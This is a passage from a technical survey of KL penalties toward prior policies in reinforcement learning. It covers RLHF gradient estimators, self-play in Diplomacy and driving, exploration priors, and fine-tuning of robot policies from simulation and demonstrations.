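Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Drawing n replies and keeping the one with the highest score gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. By this formula, Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 60,000 replies. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than choosing the best of n replies to get the same improvement. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, so a budget in nats does not by itself measure how hard a system has optimised.

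Newer experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the penalty can do more than set a stopping point. They trained models on general instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The table shows win rates against reference replies, judged by another language model.

| Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
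| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every size, even though the runs without it could also be stopped at a good point. This does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal divergence. The penalised runs also had an extra setting to tune. The last column shows a different penalty, on the size of the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the network's weights. It did better without any KL term, so staying close to the prior is not the only protection against a flawed reward model. However, this penalty uses no information from the prior, so it offers no obvious way to choose between behaviours with equal reward.

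### How the code changes the effective strength

A program cannot add up the divergence over every possible reply, so it estimates the divergence from replies that the policy writes. Write x for ln(π/π0), the log-ratio for one sampled output. Three common estimators are

k1 = x, k2 = x²/2, and k3 = exp(−x) − 1 + x.

The k1 and k3 estimators both average to the true divergence. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less when the two policies are similar. But training depends on the gradient, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient.

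The program can either subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating the estimate generally gives the wrong gradient. Liu and colleagues explain the errors by the weight each method gives a sampled output. For the true divergence the weight is x, so outputs that the policy favours more than the prior does become less likely, and those it favours less become more likely.

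| Method | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | x | Correct |
| k2 in the loss | x | Correct |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | Zero on average, so only noise |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − exp(−x) | Correct only when x is near 0 |
| k3 in the reward | exp(−x) − 1 + x | Also penalises outputs the policy neglects |

GRPO uses the fourth method, which Liu and colleagues call a biased first-order approximation. If the policy makes an output 100 times as likely as the prior did, this method gives a weight of 0.99 instead of the correct 4.6. If the policy makes it 100 times less likely, the method gives −99 instead of −4.6. The pull toward the prior is therefore too weak on outputs the policy has learned to favour, and it can be far too strong when the policy samples an output it now rarely produces.

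For a single choice, the average gradient of this method equals the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π0 ‖ π). Outcomes with equal reward keep their prior odds under that penalty too, so the method still uses the prior to break ties. However, it is much worse than the ordinary penalty at keeping the policy close to the prior. At β = 0.5, the ordinary penalty limits the overrated reply in the earlier example to 0.7% of outputs, while the reversed penalty lets it reach about 50%. This calculation treats the reply as one choice. If a bad habit involved many tokens, the penalty would counteract it somewhat at each one.

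Experiments mostly agree with this analysis. Liu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model at β = 0.5, and k1 in the loss gave nearly the same results as no penalty. The model stayed closer to the prior with k2 in the loss than with k3. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two larger models at several values of β. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, which also gave better results on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Training was often unstable with k1 in the loss, where a larger β only adds noise, and it collapsed with k3 in the reward. GRPO's method was stable despite its bias.

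Another error is to ignore that an early token affects which situations come later, and so how far the model will diverge from the prior in them. Tang and Munos point out that some programs do this and compute only part of the gradient. Liu and colleagues' proof that k2 in the loss is correct treats the whole reply as one action, so it does not cover programs that apply k2 to each token separately. Ignoring the effect on later situations matters when the prior is supposed to supply missing task information, because the learner then gets no credit for reaching situations where the prior indicates what to do. This happened with one of the methods in Li and colleagues' parking experiments.

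All these results assume that the current policy generated the samples. Large training systems often use replies from a slightly older version of the policy, and Shah and colleagues note that none of the methods they tested gives the correct gradient in that case. Two projects that both use β = 0.1 may therefore apply quite different penalties.

### A fixed prior or the latest policy

Many algorithms also limit how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version. PPO does this by ignoring gains from changes beyond a set ratio, and others use a KL penalty toward the most recent version.

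If every update maximises reward minus λ times the divergence from the latest policy, the prior is reset at every step, and after t updates the policy is proportional to π0·exp(t·r/λ). A larger λ slows the process but does not change where it ends, because the updates continue until only the top-scoring outputs remain. If the reward is wrong, the policy eventually exploits the error in full.

In this calculation, outputs with equal reward keep their original odds forever. In real training, however, a batch of samples that happens to contain more hovering than landing may shift the odds toward hovering, and the next update starts from the shifted odds. A penalty toward a fixed prior corrects this drift, since moving back toward the prior's odds reduces the penalty without lowering the reward. A penalty toward the latest policy does not correct it, so it can steady training but cannot preserve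 the prior's information about the task.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that limiting divergence from the prior comes into conflict with limiting divergence from the latest policy, because fewer policies are close to both as the policy moves away from the prior. They replace the two limits with one penalty, which gives weight w to divergence from the fixed prior and 1 − w to divergence from the latest policy. This is equivalent to penalising divergence from a blend of the two, proportional to π0^w · π_latest^(1−w). On a test of helpful replies, the combined penalty raised the win rate against the starting model from 81% to 88%, or to 90% with PPO's usual limit added.

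If the combined update runs until the policy stops changing, the final policy is proportional to π0·exp(r/(wβ)). This is the ordinary optimum with a coefficient of wβ, so the latest-policy term affects only the path to it. Part of the improvement may come from this lower effective coefficient, but not all of it, because He and colleagues also found higher reward at the same divergence from the prior.

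Some recent methods keep only the latest-policy term. Zhang penalises divergence from the version of the policy that collected the data, with no separate prior. The method is meant for agents whose tasks can last minutes, which means old versions may still be producing data after the learner has updated. Lambert describes a similar shift in other work on agents that use tools, where the main danger is divergence from the policy that generated the data. In one project on agents that work in a computer terminal, training became less stable when tasks took more than ten turns. A small penalty toward the starting model made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version used β = 0.

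## Games and driving: priors learned from human play

When a task involves other people, the goal can be clear but the best action still uncertain, because it depends on what the others will do. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which one local drivers follow.

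Developers often train systems for such tasks by self-play, in which the learner's partners are copies of itself. Copies that all keep left earn the full reward, as do copies that all keep right. But among people who keep right 90% of the time, a car that keeps left earns only 0.1 on average. Self-play doesn't reveal which side people keep to, but a policy that imitates them contains that information.

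With copies as partners, a small KL penalty does not always settle which convention wins. Let p be the share of meetings in which the copies keep right. Keeping right then earns p and keeping left earns 1 − p, so by the formula for a single choice, the best policy has odds of

p / (1 − p) = 9 · exp[(2p − 1)/β],

where 9 is the prior's odds of keeping right. If β is above about 0.18, the only solution is to keep right nearly always. Below that, keeping left is also stable. At β = 0.1, a car whose copies keep left does best to keep left on more than 99.9% of meetings, because switching alone would lose almost all the reward. Training that starts from the prior, or from random driving, still ends up on the right. But if the copies have drifted to keeping right on fewer than about 36% of meetings, the penalty no longer brings them back. For a single learner, any positive β breaks a tie in principle.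 In self-play, the penalty also has to act before a rival convention takes hold.

### Why self-play does badly among people in Diplomacy

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and a player wins by holding 18. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support an attack or defence by another player's unit, and a player without allies rarely does well. In the "no-press" version the players cannot talk, so they propose alliances through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The average score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

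In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. No such guarantee exists when success depends on allies. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, DORA and agents built from human data each played in a way that worked mainly among their own kind. One agent built from human data did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, and one DORA did poorly among six agents built from human data.

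More training would not solve this problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compare it to language, since agents that invent their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing power.

### Search with a penalty: piKL

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, apply the KL penalty while the agent is choosing its move. Their method, piKL, needs a policy network trained to imitate human players, which serves as the prior, and a value network that estimates each player's final score from a position. On each turn it takes up to 30 likely moves for each player from the policy network. It then simulates the turn many times, with every player choosing among their own candidates, and keeps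 the average score Q(a) that each move a would have earned against the others' simulated choices. After each round, each player's policy becomes proportional to

exp{[Q(a) + β·ln π0(a)] / (κ + β)},

where κ is a temperature that falls toward zero as the rounds continue. Once κ is negligible, this is π0·exp(Q/β), the solution for a single choice with Q in place of the reward. But Q depends on what the other six players do, and they pay the same penalty. So the prior both restrains the agent's own moves and shapes its forecast of everyone else's.

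At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. At β = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. In a mixed pool of agents, piKL averaged a score of 32.9%, while an agent with a different search method and no penalty averaged 31.3%. Each average had a standard error of 0.7 points.

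These gains are modest, probably because the search without a penalty also used human play. It covered only moves that were likely under the imitation policy, and its value network was trained on human games.

Jacob and colleagues also tested search in chess and Go, using a standard algorithm that implicitly applies the reversed penalty, KL(π0 ‖ π). With suitable settings, search won most of its games against the imitation policy and predicted human moves more accurately. For moves by chess players rated about 1,900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. The prior makes the program's style more human, but a program does not need human conventions to win these games.

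### A range of coefficients

piKL uses a single β both to predict human players and to choose the agent's moves, but a high value makes the predictions realistic, while a low value allows stronger moves. Bakhtin and colleagues separate these uses in a variant called DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL", where lambda is their symbol for β). In each round of the simulation, every player draws a β at random from a set such as 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The agent then makes its actual move with β = 0.0001.

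Suppose people play move B ten times as often as move A, but A would raise a player's expected score by one percentage point.

| β | Odds of A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 to 1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.27 to 1 | 21% |
| 0.001 | 2,200 to 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | e^100 to 10 | practically 100% |

If the four values are equally likely, the forecast probability that another player chooses A is 58%, while the agent plays A almost every time. A forecast based on any one of these coefficients would imply that other players either nearly ignore A's advantage or are nearly certain to choose A. The mixture allows for players of different skill, and for people who play by habit in familiar positions and calculate in others. On the first turn, the agent uses higher coefficients and plays with β = 0.01, so that its openings are varied and resemble human ones.

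The full system also uses DiL-piKL during self-play. The search picks the moves in each training game, and the policy and value networks learn from the results, while the imitation prior stays fixed. The value network therefore learns how much a position is worth when human-like players continue from it. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents this way. Diplodocus-Low used coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.1 in training, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1.

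### The 2022 tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the agents in 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and each of the four agents played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a machine but not which one. They earned an hourly wage whatever their results, which reduced the incentive to collude. Each turn lasted five minutes, and games ended at a random time so that nobody could plan for a known last turn.

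The table shows average scores in the tournament and in separate games among a pool of programs.

| Agent | Use of human play in training | Among programs | Among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty for every player | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for every player | 28% | 27% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, with human-like candidate moves throughout self-play | 20% | not entered |
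| BRBot | Partners follow the imitation policy, no penalty on the agent | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | not entered |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Among the 43 participants that played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA thirty-second on a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents and the starting position. Scores in the games with people have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so Diplodocus-High is clearly better than DORA but not clearly better than BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not prove that Diplodocus-High outplays the best humans.

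BRBot was not penalised for departing from human play, but it trained with partners who followed the imitation policy, so it could learn human conventions from their responses. The tournament therefore shows that an agent needs information about human play, but gives only weak evidence that penalising the agent's own policy is the best way to supply it.

The games among programs are stronger evidence for the penalty. DNVI started from networks trained on human games but scored barely above the 14.3% average, and its predictions of human moves got worse as self-play went on. Starting from human play was not enough, because nothing kept the agent close to it. However, DNVI also used a different search method, and five of the eight programs in the pool used DiL-piKL, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

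Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as both the strongest and their preferred partner, though one expert thought Diplodocus-Low very weak. They complained that DORA picked needless fights. BRBot was well adapted to human partners but still misused their signals. One expert noted that it offered support to every neighbour at once, so they could not tell which of them it would ally with.

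### Driving among recorded people

Driving has the same structure. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars by self-play in 200 traffic scenes from a Waymo dataset. A car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and 0 otherwise, and it was removed from the scene if it crashed or went off the road. They trained the prior by imitation on only 30 minutes of human driving. The table shows results on 10,000 new scenes, in which the other cars were either copies of the learner or replays of recorded human drivers.

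| Other cars | KL penalty | Goal reached | Collisions | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | No | 85.7% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| Copies | Yes | 86.7% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Recorded people | No | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Recorded people | Yes | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The penalty made little difference to how often the cars reached their goals when driving among copies of themselves, but it nearly halved collisions when they drove among recorded human drivers. This is what one would expect if self-play had found a workable convention that differed from the human one. On the training scenes, the penalty also cut the average distance from the recorded human path by about 60%. The imitation policy alone reached its goal in only 44% of the new scenes with recorded drivers, so the penalised cars combined human habits with a skill at reaching goals that their prior lacked.

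Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with far more simulated experience (20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving). The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They tested the policy in new scenes with recorded human drivers.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty, 30 minutes of human data |
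|---|---|---|
| Goal reached with no collision or off-road event | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Collision caused by the car | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Off road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The penalised cars caused a third as many collisions as the unpenalised cars, but they left the road more often, so the overall success rate hardly changed. The collisions they caused were also milder, with 2.0% changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% of those caused by unpenalised cars.

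Human data did not make up for a lack of varied practice. When self-play used only ten scenes, cars with and without the penalty both caused collisions in about 14% of tests. With only ten minutes of human driving data, total collisions rose to 3.9%, higher than with no penalty.

### Convention or caution?

A car that collides less often with recorded drivers has not necessarily learned their conventions. Recorded drivers cannot react, so a car may hit them less often just by hanging back. Cornelisse and colleagues found that cars trained with the penalty did drive more slowly, taking an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 without it.

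The reward favoured faster driving. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a goal reached after 38 steps is worth 0.68 at the start, and one reached after 64 steps is worth 0.53. The penalty therefore did more than break a tie, because it made the cars give up reward to drive at a human pace. The reward was misspecified in this respect, and a designer could have corrected it directly by removing the advantage of arriving early.

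Other results suggest that the cars learned human driving conventions as well as caution. In 200 difficult scenes with many crossing paths, the penalty with 30 minutes of data cut collisions caused by the car from 4.9% to 2.6% among recorded people, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among cars following a simple distance-keeping rule. General caution should help in both settings, so it may not fully explain the larger gain among people. However, the difference is small relative to the errors, and the rule-following cars, unlike the recorded people, could brake to avoid a crash.

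Cornelisse and colleagues also trained cars against recorded human drivers instead of copies of the learner. These cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with recorded drivers, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. As with BRBot, human partners can supply the convention during training, but recorded drivers are limited partners because they follow the same path whatever the learner does.

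The older alternative is to write the conventions into the reward. The earlier system GIGAFLOW produced natural driving from self-play without human demonstrations, but its designers had to tune nine reward terms and vary the simulated conditions.

### What the driving prior contributes

In a separate experiment, *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) examined which part of the penalty matters, using a large traffic model as the prior. The prior sees the whole scene, whereas each trained car sees only its surroundings. Realism was measured by comparing the cars' speed, distance to other cars, position on the road and similar features with those in recorded driving.

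| Training signal | Realism | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 |
| Goal reward and log-prior | 0.69 | 21.1 |
| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| KL penalty, with charges for collisions and leaving the road | 0.74 | 4.7 |

Adding the prior's log-probability as a reward did not help, while the full KL penalty did. Chang and colleagues found that the log-prior reward made behaviour less varied, as expected without the KL penalty's entropy bonus. Cars that received no reward for reaching a goal (last row) drove at least as realistically as those that did. The people in the recordings were driving to destinations, so the prior already included a tendency to make progress.

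The realism score is not independent evidence of good driving, because the prior and the test both come from human recordings. A penalty for departing from the prior should therefore raise the score almost by construction. Chang and colleagues describe a simulated car that received a lower realism score for driving safely straight on when the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Collisions with recorded drivers are a better test of whether a car can share the road.

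*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) took a policy that imitated drivers in Boston and adapted it to Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The method, NOMAD, ran self-play on Singapore's road map with a penalty for deviating from the Boston policy. Training used no data from Singaporean drivers. The direction of traffic had to come from the map and the cars' starting points and goals, while the Boston prior supplied habits that carry over, such as how smoothly people drive. The share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42% to over 90%, and the realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. Both gains are measured against the unadapted Boston policy, so they show the benefit of the whole method, not of the penalty alone.

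NOMAD and both systems by Cornelisse and co-workers use the reversed penalty, KL(π0 ‖ π), which is large mainly when the learner drops actions that people often take. They apply it separately in each visited situation, so the learner is not rewarded for reaching situations where the prior is a good guide. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether their penalty can make up for everything the reward leaves out.

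### Where the prior mainly helps exploration

Other well-known systems use human priors for a different purpose. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind agent, plays two-player matches of the war game StarCraft II. It first learned to predict the actions in recorded human games, then trained to win as often as possible against a mixture of opponents (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone produced a capable player. An early imitation agent beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, according to Google DeepMind (2019), and Packt Hub quotes the researchers as saying that a later version's starting policy was better than 84% of active players.

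Training then included a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. Jacob and colleagues quote its stated purpose, which was to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". Winning requires long sequences of sensible actions, which random play would almost never produce. An agent that stopped using some human openings might also never learn to counter them. The prior makes the strongest strategy easier to find, but a perfect search would not need human conventions, because a two-player match has a clear winner and needs no allies.

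*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a policy that learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools, from online videos of people playing. After further training with rewards, the policy could make a diamond pickaxe, which requires many earlier steps in the right order. The paper calls the human behaviour the policy learned an "exploration prior".

Suppose a tool requires ten skills in a row. A random player that gets each one right one time in 100 succeeds about once in 10^20 attempts. If imitation raises each chance to one half, the player succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough for the reward to reinforce the whole sequence.

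These skills can also disappear before they earn any reward. If training on the first five steps happened to cut the chance of each later skill from one half to one in 20, the chance of success would fall to about one in 100 million. A KL penalty discourages such a loss even while the reward is zero. But it applies only in situations the learner visits, so it protects a later skill mostly by limiting changes to the parts of the network that earlier steps also use.

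Once a Minecraft agent reliably makes the pickaxe, the reward is enough to maintain the skills involved, and a designer can reduce the KL penalty. In Diplomacy, the reward is never enough to maintain human conventions, because copies of an agent that abandon them together can still score well against each other. Self-play therefore needs either a lasting penalty or partners who still play like people.

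## Robots: priors from simulation and demonstration

A robot working alone has no human conventions to match, but its feedback often leaves out most of the task. Someone may ask an arm to stack blocks more neatly, or to stay out of one corner of the table, and assume it will keep doing its job. The prior policy has to provide the rest of the behaviour, and that behaviour depends on whether the prior came from human demonstrations or from a simulator.

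### What each source puts into the prior

A person usually demonstrates a task by operating the robot remotely. A prior trained to imitate these demonstrations learns the person's goal along with their habits, such as pausing before a delicate contact or moving slowly because the controls are awkward.

A prior trained in simulation is optimised for a reward that a designer wrote. In the MEREQ project, for example, Chen and colleagues trained a driving prior with a reward of 0.4 for high speed, −0.5 for a collision, and no term for lanes. The designer knows this goal exactly, but the policy also adapts to the simulator's physics, which may misrepresent friction, delays or the way soft objects deform.

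Wrong physics changes the implicit reward. Suppose the prior is soft-optimal in the simulator for a reward r0, with entropy weight α. Its log-probabilities then satisfy

α·ln π0(a|s) = r0(s,a) + γ·E_sim[V0(s′)] − V0(s),

where E_sim averages over the next states that the simulator would produce. On the real robot, the next state follows different probabilities. Adding and subtracting γ·E_real[V0(s′)] gives

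α·ln π0(a|s) = r0(s,a) + γ·E_real[V0(s′)] − V0(s) + γ·D(s,a),

D(s,a) = E_sim[V0(s′)] − E_real[V0(s′)].

The V0 terms outside D still cancel over a run, but D remains. The log-prior therefore acts as the old reward plus a bonus for every action that leads to better results in the simulator than in reality. This follows from the algebra and is not an experimental finding.

For example, suppose a robot has one push to slide a puck to a target near the edge of a table. The reward is 2 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, and α and γ are both 1. The real table is more slippery than the simulated one, so a firm push sends the puck over the edge.

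| Push | Value in simulator | Value on real table | D | ln π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.13 |
| Gentle | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2.13 |

The prior pushes firmly 88% of the time. If the new feedback concerns only something else, such as noise, a KL penalty preserves this mistake. A real-world reward of 1 for reaching the target would make firm and gentle pushes equally likely at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, it would make the gentle push about 3,000 times as likely as the firm one. To correct the error, the designer must therefore put part of the old task back into the reward.

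*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which studies language-model agents, points out that state values do not cancel exactly along a single run when transitions are random. The resulting errors average out to zero if the simulator has the right transition probabilities, but they push the learner in a consistent direction if those probabilities are wrong.

Demonstrations on the real robot avoid D as long as the hardware and surroundings stay the same, because the demonstrator worked under the real physics.

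### Motions transfer better than actions

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*. They argue that the motions that complete a task in simulation can also complete it in the real world, even when the actions needed to produce them differ. In their example, the simulator omits a pendulum's friction, but the real pendulum moves exactly as the simulated one did if the motor adds enough torque to cancel that friction.

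A KL penalty would apply to that extra torque. If the prior is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the emergency-stop experiments, an adjustment of 0.1 adds 2 nats of KL divergence at every step, although the motion has not changed.

Yin and colleagues instead keep the simulator's state values, V_sim, and give the robot the reward

r(s) + γ·V_sim(s′) − V_sim(s),

where s′ is the state that the real robot reached. In the puck example, this favours the gentle push, because the puck ends up somewhere valuable. Over a whole run the added terms would cancel and leave the best policy unchanged. The method therefore looks only one or four steps ahead, so that V_sim still counts at the end of each short stretch.

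They tested it on a real robot arm, which had to hammer a nail, insert a table leg, and push a puck, a towel and a soft ball. The simulator represented the towel and the ball as pucks. Policies transferred directly from simulation did poorly, even after training on many variations of the physics. With the new method, the arm reached 100% success on hammering and pushing within an hour of fine-tuning, and 70% on insertion within two hours. Ordinary fine-tuning from the same simulator was slower and sometimes lost skills.

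None of the comparison methods used an explicit penalty for leaving the simulator's policy, so the experiment does not measure how much harm D would do. It does support the idea that state values from the simulator can remain useful under real physics even when its action probabilities do not. The method's theory requires that, in every state, some real action makes as much progress as V_sim implies. A motor too weak to lift the hammer would violate that condition.

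Other projects adapt the prior to the new physics. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) trains a humanoid's policy in 1,000 simulated environments, with a compact description of the physics as an extra input, then tunes that description on the real robot. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses real recordings to correct a learned model of a legged robot's dynamics, then fine-tunes the policy inside that model. Using only a small number of PPO updates limits the policy's divergence from its starting point without an explicit KL penalty.

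### Preferences on top of demonstrations

When the physics stays the same, the prior can supply a task that the new reward leaves out. Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) test this in *FDPP* with diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of actions by removing random noise in steps. They first trained the policies on human demonstrations of two simulated tasks. In Push-T, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In the other, an arm stacks a red block on a green one.

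A person then compared 1,024 pairs of states for each new preference, and a second network learned a reward from these comparisons. For Push-T, the person wanted the tool to avoid an area at the bottom right. For stacking, one preference was for centred blocks and another was for blocks turned to the same angle. PPO fine-tuned each policy on the learned reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original policy.

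The probability of a finished action sequence is hard to compute because many denoising paths can lead to it, so the method adds up the divergence at each denoising step instead. This sum is never smaller than the divergence between the finished actions, and it also penalises the learner for reaching the same action by a different path.

| Preference | Measure of preference, before → after | Success at original task, before → after |
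|---|---|---|
| Push-T, avoid area | Runs avoiding it: 0% → 100% | 98% → 90% |
| Stack, centred | Final offset: 3.9 cm → 0.9 cm | 88% → 92% |
| Stack, aligned | Final angle error: 33° → 21° | 88% → 96% |

(The paper's text describes the first row as runs entering the area, but its other results make sense only if the figures refer to avoiding it.)

The detour in Push-T raised the average run from 58 steps to 120. Runs are limited to 200 steps, which may explain some of the drop in success. In stacking, the preferences and the task reinforce each other, since a centred block is less likely to fall.

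The coefficient β had its clearest effect in Push-T. The tool kept to its old routes when β was large, and when β was small it followed the new reward but often failed to move the block to the target. The learned reward depends only on the tool's position, so a tool that stays on the preferred side of the table can score well without touching the block. In stacking, the effect of β on success was less regular. Chen and colleagues conclude that the designer has to tune β and list automatic tuning as future work.

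### Inferring only what is missing

When a person takes control of a robot, the correction also reveals a preference, but it reflects both the old task and the new requirement. In *MEREQ*, Chen and colleagues infer only the residual reward, the part that the prior does not already pursue. They write it as a weighted sum of features, such as being in the right-hand lane. A feature's weight goes up if the person's corrections contain more of it than the current policy's runs do, and down if they contain less. Residual Q-learning then updates the policy, and the cycle repeats.

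The method also counts the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as good behaviour. This reduced the number of corrections needed in a simulated bottle-pushing task but made no clear difference in simulated driving.

The tests with people used two tasks. In simulated highway driving, the person wanted the car to keep right. In the other task, a real Fanuc arm pushed a wine bottle, and the person wanted it to push near the base so the bottle would not tip over. The table shows how many steps of human control each method needed before the person intervened less than 5% of the time.

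| Task | Residual reward only | Full reward, starting from prior | Full reward, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle | 423 | 564 | 879 |

Each figure averages three trials. Starting from the prior reduced human effort, and continuing to use the prior during learning reduced it further. Part of the second reduction may come from the choice of features, because the residual reward included only those on which the person was expected to differ from the prior. If the designer left out the relevant feature, the method could not recover the person's preference.

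The bottle test does not settle the problem of changed physics either. Policy updates ran in a simulator, where the prior's state values still cancel. A mismatch between simulated and real physics would affect the finished policy on the real arm, but the task involved slow pushes, which the simulator may have modelled accurately enough.

### Adding the log-prior while the robot acts

At each step, *Residual-MPPI* uses a dynamics model to simulate what the prior would do over the next few steps. It adds random changes to that plan to produce many alternatives and scores each by its new reward plus β·ln π0. It then averages the changes, giving exponentially more weight to those with better scores, and repeats from the next state.

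Wang and colleagues applied this to GT Sophy 1.0, a program that has beaten the best human players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy often cuts across the grass, which would be risky in a real car. The new reward penalised leaving the track, and the planner had access to GT Sophy's policy but not its original reward.

| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Off-course steps |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | 117.8 | 93.1 |
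| Planner | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Planner, dynamics model updated | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Residual Q-learning, 80,000 laps | 130.0 | 0.9 |

The planner needed about 2,000 laps to learn the dynamics and another 100 for the update. Residual Q-learning still could not finish a lap after 2,000 laps of training, and it eventually learned to drive very cautiously.

Without the log-prior, the planner failed at the first corner. The new reward alone is highest for any car that stays on the track, including one that stands still. Another planner, given both the old task's reward and the new one, also failed because it looked only a short distance ahead. The log-prior compensates for this short planning distance because it reflects long-term value, so an action that will make the car take the next corner badly already gets a low score.

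On three of four simulated robots, however, a planner that ignored the log-prior did about as well as one that included it, probably because it also searched for plans near the prior's. On the fourth, Ant, where the new reward was again for moving sideways, including the log-prior raised the total reward from 6,104 to 6,847.

The racing prior and the planner both operated under the same simulated physics. On a real car, the dynamics model could learn the real road's dynamics while ln π0 still reflected the simulated road. Wang and colleagues identify this gap between simulation and reality as an obstacle for future work.

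### Penalties on real robots

Recent robot priors are often vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, fine-tuned one on four real tasks that require great precision: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. They first adapted the VLA with one to ten hours of demonstrations per task, then froze it. A small second network received a summary of the VLA's internal state and its suggested movement, and learned to maximise

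estimated value − β·‖a − a0‖²,

where a0 is the VLA's suggestion. The penalty has the same squared-distance form as the one in RIFT. If a person took over, their movement replaced the VLA's suggestion in the stored data, so the penalty then pulled the learner toward the correction.

After 15 minutes to five hours of robot data per task, success on the difficult screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the hardest phases of the tasks ran up to three times as fast. On the Ethernet task, removing the penalty by setting β to 0 hurt performance more than removing any other component. Xu and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because the network then had to search a space of 140 numbers for each short movement.

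The prior has a narrower role here than in FDPP. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, so the reward already covered the task. The estimate of future value also excluded the penalty, as it did in one of the parking experiments.

Before fine-tuning, the VLA often approached the Ethernet port, backed away and tried again. The tuned policy inserted the plug in one motion. If the plug caught, the policy pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstrator had done. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

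Other VLA work uses similar penalties. *MARS* (2026) also penalises squared distance from a VLA's suggestions, to prevent large departures early in training. *VLAW* (2026) derives its updates from the KL-penalised objective and tests them on real tasks with soft objects and frequent contact.

### A frozen policy with a learned correction

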